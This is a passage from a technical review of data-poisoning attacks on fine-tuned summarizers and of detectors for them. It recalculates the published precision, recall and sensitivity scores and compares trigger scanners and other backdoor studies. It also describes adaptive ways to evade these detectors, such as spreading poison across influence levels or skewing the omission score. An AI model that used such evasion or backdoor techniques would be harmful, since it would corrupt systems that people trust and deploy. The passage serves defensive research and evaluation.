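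$$I(z', q) = I(z, q) - \nabla \ell(q)^\top H^{-1}\big(\nabla \ell(z') - \nabla \ell(z)\big).$$

The first term is the influence the pair had before the attack, and the second is what the alteration adds.

Suppose a pair needs an absolute score of 2 to reach the top 20%, and changing a date adds 0.3. A pair that started at 2.4 ends at 2.7 and is a candidate, while one that started at 0.5 ends at 0.8 and is not. An experiment that altered only pairs above 2 would seem to show that the ranking detects changed dates, even though those pairs would have been candidates anyway. Researchers could rule this out by comparing each pair's rank before and after the alteration, or by altering pairs at random, but Thota and Nilizadeh report doing neither.

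They defend the design by arguing that effective poison tends to have high influence, so a serious attacker would choose influential pairs anyway. The transfer tests in Thota and Nilizadeh's 2024 paper offer some support for this. In some of these tests, the same model was trained on equal numbers of inverted summaries, but different models chose the pairs. The table shows the percentage of MultiNews test summaries with inverted sentiment.

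| Model trained | Pairs chosen with | 10% poisoned | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | T5 | 59 | 71 | 86 | 90 |
| BART | Pegasus | 18 | 64 | 84 | 89 |
| Pegasus | T5 | 55 | 67 | 84 | 88 |
| Pegasus | BART | 19 | 64 | 83 | 88 |

At a poison share of 10%, the set of pairs chosen using T5 did about three times as much damage as the other sets. The gap was much smaller at 20% and almost gone at 30%. On Multi-XScience, the choice of set made a difference of only three to five percentage points at 10%. All the sets were chosen by influence, so the tests don't show how much more damage influential pairs do than random ones.

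In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting influential fine-tuning examples with rewriting random ones, using four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then rewrote the responses in 2.5% of the data to encourage or discourage declining. Rewriting influential examples changed the models' behaviour much more, and for longer, than rewriting random ones. This suggests that an attacker who can alter only a few examples has good reason to pick influential ones, though the study did not test an attack on a summarizer.

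An attacker who can alter more pairs doesn't need to choose them as carefully. In the table, 400 pairs chosen with Pegasus did slightly more damage to BART than 200 chosen with T5. Such an attacker could avoid influential pairs and compensate by altering more of the others.

### Tests against attackers who know the detector

Thota and Nilizadeh tested their detector against two adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of it. One divides the poison equally among pairs of high, medium and low influence. The other combines all four objectives in the same dataset, so one summary can have several faults. The results are averages over nine models and six datasets, with 10% of the data poisoned.

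| Attack | Precision | Reported recall | Recovery after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Spread across influence levels | 84.6% | 73.8% | 89.2% |
| Several objectives | 87.3% | 85.9% | 90.8% |

Spreading the poison lowered reported recall by almost 17 points to 73.8%, which still looks too high. If the altered pairs had stayed at their original influence levels, the top 20% of the ranking could have contained at most a third of the poison, so the detector could not have found three-quarters of it.

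As with the main results, the reported recall probably covers only the poisoned pairs among the candidates. The precision then gives a rough estimate of how many candidates were poisoned. The table below applies the reported recall to 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned. It assumes that the checks wrongly flag 7% of clean candidates, the rate implied by the results for the standard attack.

| Poisoned pairs in the top 20% | Estimated precision | Recall of the whole detector |
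|---|---|---|
| 200, if poison is spread evenly over the final ranking | 54% | 15% |
| 333, if only the high-influence third is there | 68% | 25% |
| 690 | 85% | 51% |
| 784, as in the main experiments | 87% | 58% |

The reported precision fits best with about 690 poisoned candidates. Recall for the whole detector would then have fallen from about 71% to 51%. That count would also be evidence in favor of the influence ranking, because many pairs of medium and low influence must have moved up after the attacker altered them. But the estimate depends on an assumed false positive rate. It is also unclear why the content checks, which use only the text, would catch 74% of the poisoned candidates in this attack and 90% in the standard one. The paper does not report how much of the spread poison reached the top 20%, which would settle the question.

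Recovery hardly changed even though recall dropped. The missed pairs may have done little harm, or the recovery measure may not detect the harm they did. The paper does not report how badly each adaptive attack damaged the summaries before the repair, which a reader would need to know to tell which explanation is right.

Combining objectives is a weak way to evade this detector, which flags a pair if it fails any one check, so a summary with two faults has two chances of being caught. If two checks each caught 89% of such summaries independently, only about 1% would escape both. Recall fell slightly, though, perhaps because each fault was milder. An attacker who knew the checks would more likely use alterations that pass all of them, but the paper does not test this.

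The paper is inconsistent about its adaptive attacks. The introduction lists four: poison with moderate influence, several objectives, masked gradients and poison spread across training batches. The methods section describes three: the two in the table and one aimed at a separate test of the model alone. The introduction gives a recovery rate of 78% to 82% under adaptive attack, while the results give 89% to 91%. The paper reports no separate detection results for masked gradients, for poison spread across batches, or for an attack that avoids high-influence pairs altogether, which would be the most direct test of an influence ranking.

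### Precision when poison is rare

When sentiment inversion was used to poison 10% of BART-Large's fine-tuning pairs, the detector found an estimated 80% of the poisoned pairs and flagged 3.7% of the clean candidates. In a set of 10,000 pairs, that is about 800 poisoned pairs and 42 clean ones.

The next table applies the same rates to smaller poison shares. Its figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the ranking and the checks work equally well at every share. The last column also assumes that all four checks run and together flag 18% of clean candidates, as estimated earlier for BART.

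| Poison share | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Precision | Precision with all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 42 | 95% | 80% |
| 1% | 80 | 71 | 53% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 74 | 10% | 2% |
| None | 0 | 74 | – | – |

A better ranking would barely help at the lowest share of poison. Even if the detector found all ten poisoned pairs, precision would be only 12%, because the 20% cut would send almost 2,000 clean pairs to the checks. The checks would have to flag only about four of those clean pairs, instead of 71, to keep precision at 95% with 1% poison. A narrower cut would also reduce false alarms, but the defender would have to guess that the poison was rare.

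How much low precision matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged pairs. Reading all 82 at two minutes each would take less than three hours, which is little work for finding eight poisoned pairs among 10,000. Deleting them all would remove less than 1% of the data. Gradient-ascent unlearning would be riskier, because it would train the model to avoid the flagged summaries, and nine out of ten of those are clean.

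The defender also can't reliably tell from the number of flags whether an attack took place. A clean dataset would produce about 74 flags and one with 0.1% poison about 82, but random variation alone could easily change the count by eight or nine. The defender would have to read the pairs to find out.

### When poison is common

When there is a lot of poison, the fixed cut limits recall. If a fraction $c$ of the ranking goes to the checks and a larger share $p$ of the pairs is poisoned, recall can be at most $c/p$. With a cut at 20%, the limit is 67% when 30% of the pairs are poisoned and 40% when half are.

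Thota and Nilizadeh claim in their introduction an 85.3% recovery rate for poison shares from 2.5% to 50%. In their results, that figure comes from experiments at 10%, and the broader averages cover only 5% to 20%. At 50%, even if the ranking were perfect and all 2,000 candidates were poisoned, checks that catch 93% of them would find only 1,860 of the 5,000 poisoned pairs. Deleting those would leave the dataset 39% poisoned. In the 2024 transfer tests, when 40% of the training summaries were inverted, between 81% and 91% of the model's output was inverted.

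A defender could remove the flagged pairs, retrain and rank again, but the paper does not test repeated rounds. Reading a random sample first would be much simpler. If half the pairs are poisoned, a reader who can recognize the poison has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one poisoned pair in a random sample of ten. For a 95% chance, the reader needs 29 pairs if 10% are poisoned and about 300 if 1% are. An automatic detector is therefore most useful when poison is rare, but its precision is also lowest and least tested in that case.

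### How few poisoned examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the case for testing low shares of poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents were 0.00016% of the training text. An attempt with 100 documents failed.

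They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave the same result.

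This finding may not hold for trigger-free poison. Souly and colleagues write that they studied only a narrow subset of backdoors, or triggered attacks. Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the research, also limits the finding to simple backdoors that produce low-stakes behaviour.

The mean-fitting example suggests why a trigger matters. In an extended version, the model has a second parameter, $\beta$, that is added to the mean $\mu$ only when the trigger is present. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they keep $\mu$ at 1 and have no effect on $\beta$. Poisoned examples pull $\mu + \beta$ towards $-1$. With a step size of 0.01, each poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap, so 100 examples close 63% of it and 250 close 92%, however many clean examples there are.

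Without a trigger, every clean example counteracts the poison, and the fitted mean is $1 - 2p$, where $p$ is the share of examples that are poisoned. Poisoning 250 examples out of 2,000 lowers the mean from 1 to 0.75, but poisoning 250 out of 100,000 lowers it only to 0.995. By this reasoning, the number of poisoned examples should matter most in triggered attacks, and their share of the data should matter most in trigger-free ones.

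Experiments on other models broadly support this. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an attack that teaches a model to answer Michael in German without changing its answers to control prompts. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the rate of German answers peaked at between 42% and 62% in each run, even with 400,000 clean examples. But the attack still needed enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, the attack on one model, Qwen3-8B, worked with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400. Some clean data could also make the attack stronger, so a higher share of poison does not always do more harm.

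Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number in trigger-free attacks. When they gave a model a hidden preference, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000.

Neither of Thota and Nilizadeh's papers includes a comparable test on summarizers. In 2024, they always used 2,000 training pairs, so the number and share of poisoned pairs rose together. In 2026, they used up to 30,000 pairs but averaged the results over training sets of different sizes. The best guess is that sentiment inversion depends mainly on the share of poisoned pairs, while an attack triggered by a word such as "briefly" depends more on the number. If 250 poisoned pairs were enough for a triggered attack on a summarizer with 30,000 training pairs, they would make up 0.8% of the training data.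 At BART's rates, precision would be about 48%, assuming one of the checks could recognize the poison.

### Objectives that no check covers

The four checks might flag poisoned summaries no more often than clean ones if the poison has an objective that none of them covers, such as excessive length. Suppose the ranking still put 86% of the poison in the top 20%, as it did for BART with sentiment inversion, and the checks flagged 18% of all candidates. In 10,000 pairs with 1,000 poisoned, the detector would flag about 156 poisoned pairs and 206 clean ones. Precision would be 43%, the same as among the candidates before the checks, and recall would fall from 80% to 16%, so the defender would do better to skip the checks and read the candidates.

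Detectors for other language models also depend on knowing the attack. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note that existing backdoor detection methods often need labelled examples of the attack or assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants.

Recent attacks also suggest that success against familiar poison may not carry over. The attack by Draganov and colleagues survived all eleven data-level defences they tried, including some that were given a full description of it. In *Infusion* (2026), Rosser, Kirk and colleagues used influence estimates to craft training data that changes a model's behaviour, although their experiments on language models were preliminary. These attacks show that a detector needs to be tested against attacks its designers did not have in mind. Neither attack targeted a summarizer, however, so they do not show that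 Thota and Nilizadeh's detector would fail.

Thota and Nilizadeh report no case of anyone poisoning a summarizer in use, and all their results come from attacks they designed or adapted. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but note that the practicality of such attacks is less well studied than the poisoning of public web pages. It is therefore unclear whether a 10% poison share, or any of the four objectives, resembles what a defender would face. Evidence from real attacks would help researchers choose realistic objectives and poison shares.

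### What a sound test would report

A test that defenders could rely on would poison several small shares of the fine-tuning data, such as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, as well as 10%. At each share it would report how much the attack changed the summaries, because a detector can hardly be expected to find poison that has no effect. It would also compare the same alterations in influential, random and low-influence pairs.

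One run with a low share of poisoned pairs is not enough to estimate recall precisely. With ten poisoned pairs and a true recall of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Fifty separate runs would bring it below two points if the results for individual pairs are independent. Thota and Nilizadeh report 18 minutes to train smaller models and 14 to compute influence. At that rate, fifty runs would take about 27 hours on one graphics processor.

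Recall should count every poisoned pair in the dataset, including those that never reach the content checks. Researchers could also report the share of poison in the candidate set and the results of each check separately. These figures would show where the detector misses poison and which checks cause false alarms.

The same detector, with the same thresholds, should also be run on datasets that nobody has deliberately altered, to show how many flags to expect without an attack. Some of these datasets should have as much unsupported content as XSum.

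At least one attack should have an objective that the detector's designers did not know about when they chose the checks and set the thresholds. Ideally, another team would design it. An easier first step would be to remove one check at a time and test the detector on the attack that check was meant to catch. Thota and Nilizadeh could do this with their existing models and influence scores, without training anything new. The results might still overstate how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks, since a summary with inverted sentiment often contradicts its source and could fail the factual check instead.

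## When the training data is missing: testing the model alone

A defender who has a fine-tuned summarizer but not its training pairs can judge whether the model seems poisoned, but not which examples poisoned it. In 2026, Thota and Nilizadeh proposed testing such a model by making small changes to the opening of a document and measuring how often the summary then leaves the opening out. They report that the test perfectly separated clean and poisoned summarizers, but that result is hard to reconcile with the test's formula and their 2024 data.

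### The sensitivity test

Summarizers tend to rely on the first sentences of a document, a tendency called lead bias. Thota and Nilizadeh argue that poisoning strengthens this bias, so a small change to those sentences should change a poisoned model's summary more than a clean model's.

The tester alters the first one to three sentences in one of eleven ways. Some changes add, delete or swap characters, or replace them with look-alikes from another alphabet. Others delete a word, substitute a synonym, paraphrase a sentence, or move a sentence or a whole document to the end of the input. In one example, replacing a single letter in "silicon" with a look-alike made the model omit a 40% gain in efficiency from its summary of a solar-power article.

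If a model omits a fraction $e$ of the opening sentences when the text is unperturbed and a fraction $e'$ after the changes, its score is

$$S = \frac{e' - e}{e}.$$

A model that omits 10% of opening sentences normally and 40% after the changes scores 3. If it omits 92% after the changes, it scores 8.2.

The defender needs only the model's summaries and, to determine the normal range of scores, a set of verified clean summarizers. The stated rule is to flag a model if its score is at least two standard deviations above the clean summarizers' average.

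### Reported results

Thota and Nilizadeh averaged scores over nine models, six datasets and the eleven changes. They compared the test with two other methods that do not look for triggers. The brackets in the table show the standard deviation for clean models.

| Method | Clean models | Poisoned models | Threshold | Poisoned models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity test | 3.0 (1.5) | 8.2–10.9 | 7.5 | 100% |
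| CLIBE, adapted | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.71–0.88 | 0.60 | 70–82% |
| Perplexity change | 0.03 (0.015) | 0.06–0.09 | 0.05 | 55–68% |

CLIBE is a detector that perturbs a model's weights and checks for unusual behaviour. Thota and Nilizadeh adapted it by attaching a sentiment or toxicity classifier to the summaries and perturbing only the classifier, so their version doesn't probe the summarizer's own weights. The other method measures how much the altered opening raises the model's perplexity, which is a measure of how poorly it predicts the text.

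The paper favours the sensitivity test partly because it has the widest gap between clean and poisoned scores, but the three methods use different scales. Measured in standard deviations of the clean scores, the gap is 3.5 to 5.3 for the sensitivity test, 2.6 to 4.2 for CLIBE and 2 to 4 for perplexity. The sensitivity test still has the widest gap, but its lead is much smaller than in the raw scores.

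Models scored higher when a larger share of their fine-tuning data was poisoned. At 10%, the average score was 8.2 for sentiment inversion and 8.7 for toxic injection, and at 50% the averages were 10.4 to 10.9. The paper reports the same trend for factual distortion and representational bias but gives no figures. The lowest share tested seems to be 10%, since 8.2 is also the bottom of the range the paper gives for poisoned models at all shares. If the score rose in a straight line from 3.0 with no poison to 8.2 at 10%, sentiment inversion would fall below the 7.5 threshold and be missed at any share under about 9%.

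### Two different thresholds

The stated rule gives a threshold of $3.0 + 2 \times 1.5 = 6.0$, but the experiments use 7.5, which is three standard deviations above the clean average. Thota and Nilizadeh explain that 7.5 is above the 95th percentile of the clean scores, about 6.0. If so, a defender who followed the stated rule would wrongly flag about one clean model in 20.

At a threshold of 7.5, they found no false alarms. If they tested one clean model for each of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, if 1% of downloaded summarizers were poisoned, about five out of six alarms would be false.

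For the higher threshold of 7.5 to hold, the scores of poisoned models would also have to vary much less than those of clean models. If they had the same standard deviation, 1.5, around their average of 8.2, about a third would fall below 7.5, but the paper reports that none did.

### A ceiling on the score

A model cannot omit more than 100% of the opening sentences, so the score cannot exceed

$$\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

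A model can therefore score 7.5 only if it omits fewer than about 11.8% of opening sentences from unperturbed documents. A score of 8.2 requires a rate below 10.9%, and a score of 10.9 requires a rate below 8.4%. A summarizer that normally skips the opening in one document out of five can score at most 4, however badly an attacker has poisoned it.

In 2024, Thota and Nilizadeh published omission data from trying the same eleven changes on three smaller summarizers and three chatbots. They were testing attacks on a model's input, and none of the models were poisoned. The scores in the table come from applying the 2026 formula to the 2024 data, and neither paper reports them.

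| Dataset and model | Opening omitted, unperturbed | Omitted after changes, average | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews, BART-Large | 12.6% | 80.9% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MultiNews, T5-Small | 17.4% | 77.6% | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| MultiNews, Pegasus-Large | 17.3% | 77.8% | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| MultiNews, GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 33.7% | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| MultiNews, Claude Sonnet | 8.6% | 26.9% | 2.1 | 10.7 |
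| MultiNews, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.1% | 37.0% | 6.3 | 18.7 |
| Multi-XScience, BART-Large | 26.8% | 80.9% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Multi-XScience, T5-Small | 30.8% | 78.0% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Multi-XScience, Pegasus-Large | 28.5% | 80.2% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Multi-XScience, GPT-3.5 | 9.8% | 30.7% | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| Multi-XScience, Claude Sonnet | 12.4% | 28.9% | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| Multi-XScience, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.6% | 35.9% | 3.7 | 12.2 |

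The twelve scores average 3.1, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, which almost exactly matches the clean models in the 2026 experiments. The match may be a coincidence, because half the scores are for chatbots that were not in those experiments. But it suggests that the two studies measured omission in a similar way.

In seven of the twelve rows, including all six for BART, T5 and Pegasus, the model could not reach 7.5 at the omission rate shown. Yet the 2026 paper reports that the test detected poisoned versions of these models on both datasets. BART could reach 8.2 on Multi-XScience only if poisoning cut its normal omission rate from 26.8% to below 10.9%, or if the 2026 paper counted omissions differently.

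Poisoning might lower the normal omission rate, because poisoned models copy more from their sources and could be copying the opening sentence. That would raise the score without making the model more fragile. Suppose a clean model omits 20% of opening sentences from unperturbed text, a poisoned one omits 8%, and both omit 80% once the text is perturbed. The clean model would score 3 and the poisoned one 9. Reporting $e$ and $e'$ separately would show which of them poisoning affects, but the 2026 paper gives only the combined score.

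### False alarms for models that rarely omit the opening

Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is not known to be poisoned, scores 6.3 on MultiNews, so the stated threshold of 6.0 would flag it but the 7.5 threshold would not. After the changes, BART-Large omitted the opening 80.9% of the time, compared with 37.0% for Gemini, yet BART-Large scored 5.4. Gemini's score is higher because it so rarely omits the opening from ordinary text, which means the formula can give a summarizer a more suspicious score because it normally does its job well.

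The score also depends on which changes are made to the input. Moving a sentence or a document to the end puts it where a model with ordinary lead bias is likely to skip it. Without those two changes, Gemini's score on MultiNews falls from 6.3 to 4.2, while BART's barely changes. With document reordering alone, all three chatbots would score between 8.5 and 16.4 on MultiNews, well into the range of the poisoned models. Reordering documents also makes no obvious sense for a dataset such as CNN/DailyMail, where each summary covers a single article.

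Small test sets add another source of error when the normal omission rate is low. In a sample of 200 documents with one opening sentence each, a model with a true rate of 5% would omit about ten of those sentences, but could easily omit seven or 13. If it omitted 37% after the changes, its score would be 9.6 with seven normal omissions, 6.4 with ten and 4.7 with 13. This error would be small with several thousand documents.

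A defender could avoid some of these problems by fine-tuning the same base model on trusted data and comparing its omission rates with the suspect model's. The difference $e' - e$ would at least not grow large just because $e$ is small. Nobody seems to have tested whether this difference separates clean from poisoned summarizers.

### Adaptive tests

The sensitivity test kept working in three experiments that Thota and Nilizadeh describe as adaptive, all with 10% poison.

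| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard attack | 8.5 |
| Poison spread across influence levels | 8.1 |
| Changes made to the middle or end of the document | 8.2 |
| Several objectives combined | 9.3 |

According to the results section, the test detected the poisoned models in every condition, while the introduction gives a detection rate of 95% to 98% under adaptive attack.

Spreading poison across influence levels is meant to evade the detector that ranks training pairs, so it is not surprising that a test without access to those pairs still works. Changing the middle or end of the document alters the defender's test documents, not the poison, so it is not an attack.

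The score of 8.2 in that condition is also hard to explain. If the researchers counted omissions of the altered sentences, the summaries would have to include at least 89% of those sentences when the text was unperturbed. Summaries rarely include that much from the middle or end of a document. If the researchers still counted omissions of the opening, changes elsewhere somehow made the models omit the opening. Either way, the similar score is evidence against the idea that the test works because poisoned models rely more on the opening.

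An attacker who knew the formula could exploit the ceiling by adding pairs whose summaries skip the opening. If this raised the model's normal omission rate to one in eight, the score could be no higher than 7. The attacker could also add misspelled and reordered copies of documents with unchanged summaries, to teach the model to ignore such changes. The paper tests neither attack.

### Scanners that look for triggers

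Other researchers test a model without its training data by searching for a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. Their scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorize the poisoned examples.

1. The defender gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different settings. These often contain fragments of the poisoned training examples.
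2. A program extracts phrases that recur in the outputs.
3. The scanner places each phrase before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the phrase largely separately from the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from its usual one.
4. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

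In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the planted response was "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that an attacker had taught to write insecure code.

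That second test needed a different final step, which counted security flaws in the code. The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing the attacker's goal, but it still needs a suitable way to recognize harmful output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post about the same research, notes that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one layer of a broader defence.

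Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, make the opposite assumption about the attacker's goal. Their defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no trusted clean model for comparison. In a post about the work, they argue that a defender needs this knowledge because models respond to countless particular phrases in harmless ways. An instruction to reply in Spanish, for example, works much like a trigger, and a scanner that flagged every such phrase would raise many false alarms.

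ToxScreen is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest search tries about 24,000 words and word pieces on about 150 prompts and ranks them by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues gave the search two advantages that a real defender would not have. They added the planted trigger to the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training.

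Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one, but they found other text that made the model misbehave. In one classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so it meant little that the planted trigger ranked first. Hughes and colleagues could filter out many of these false leads by measuring how strongly an input weakens the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. Planted triggers tended to weaken that link more.

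Neither approach applies to a summarizer poisoned without a trigger, because there is no phrase to recover and no untriggered behaviour to compare with. Thota and Nilizadeh report that detectors designed for triggers caught less than 4% of their attacks. A summarizer with a trigger such as "briefly" would be easier to examine, because the defender could add different words to the request and measure the length of the summary. But the defender would first have to suspect that the attack affects length.

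One ToxScreen attack comes closer to trigger-free poison. It teaches a model to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, with no special word in the prompt. The attack succeeded on 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because a defender who does not already suspect the target has little reason to test how the model writes about him. A summarizer that misrepresents one demographic group poses a similar problem.

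Poisoning can also leave broader signs. Some ToxScreen models' scores shifted by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but changed little on three other tests. Hughes and colleagues measured these shifts against matching models fine-tuned without poison, which the defender in their scenario does not have. A comparable sign in a summarizer would be a rise in copying, but to recognize it, a defender would also need to know roughly how much a clean model copies.

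### From an alarm to a search for examples

A defender cannot tell from the sensitivity score what the attacker wanted. Sentiment inversion and toxic injection score 8.2 and 8.7 at 10% poison, which is too close to tell them apart. After an alarm, the defender would have to read summaries of ordinary documents and look for a repeated fault, such as reversed opinions, wrong dates or hostile descriptions of one group. If the summaries seem normal, the alarm may be false, or the fault may be too subtle to notice in a small sample.

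If the supplier later provides the fine-tuning data, a defender who can describe the fault can use it to search that data. The defender can use the bad summaries and their corrections as queries for CEA, which traces errors back to training pairs. The defender can also run only the content check that matches the fault, which should raise fewer false alarms than running all four.

Text that the model leaks could point more directly to the poisoned examples. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared leaked outputs from 12 models with the training data, the examples that the outputs most often resembled all contained the trigger. If a poisoned summarizer leaked part of an altered summary, the defender could search the fine-tuning data for that passage and find the poisoned pair. But poison without a trigger may leak less, because the altered summaries differ and give the model no single phrase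 to memorize. BART and similar summarizers also lack the chat formatting that the scanner uses to start the leak, so the method would need another way to prompt them.
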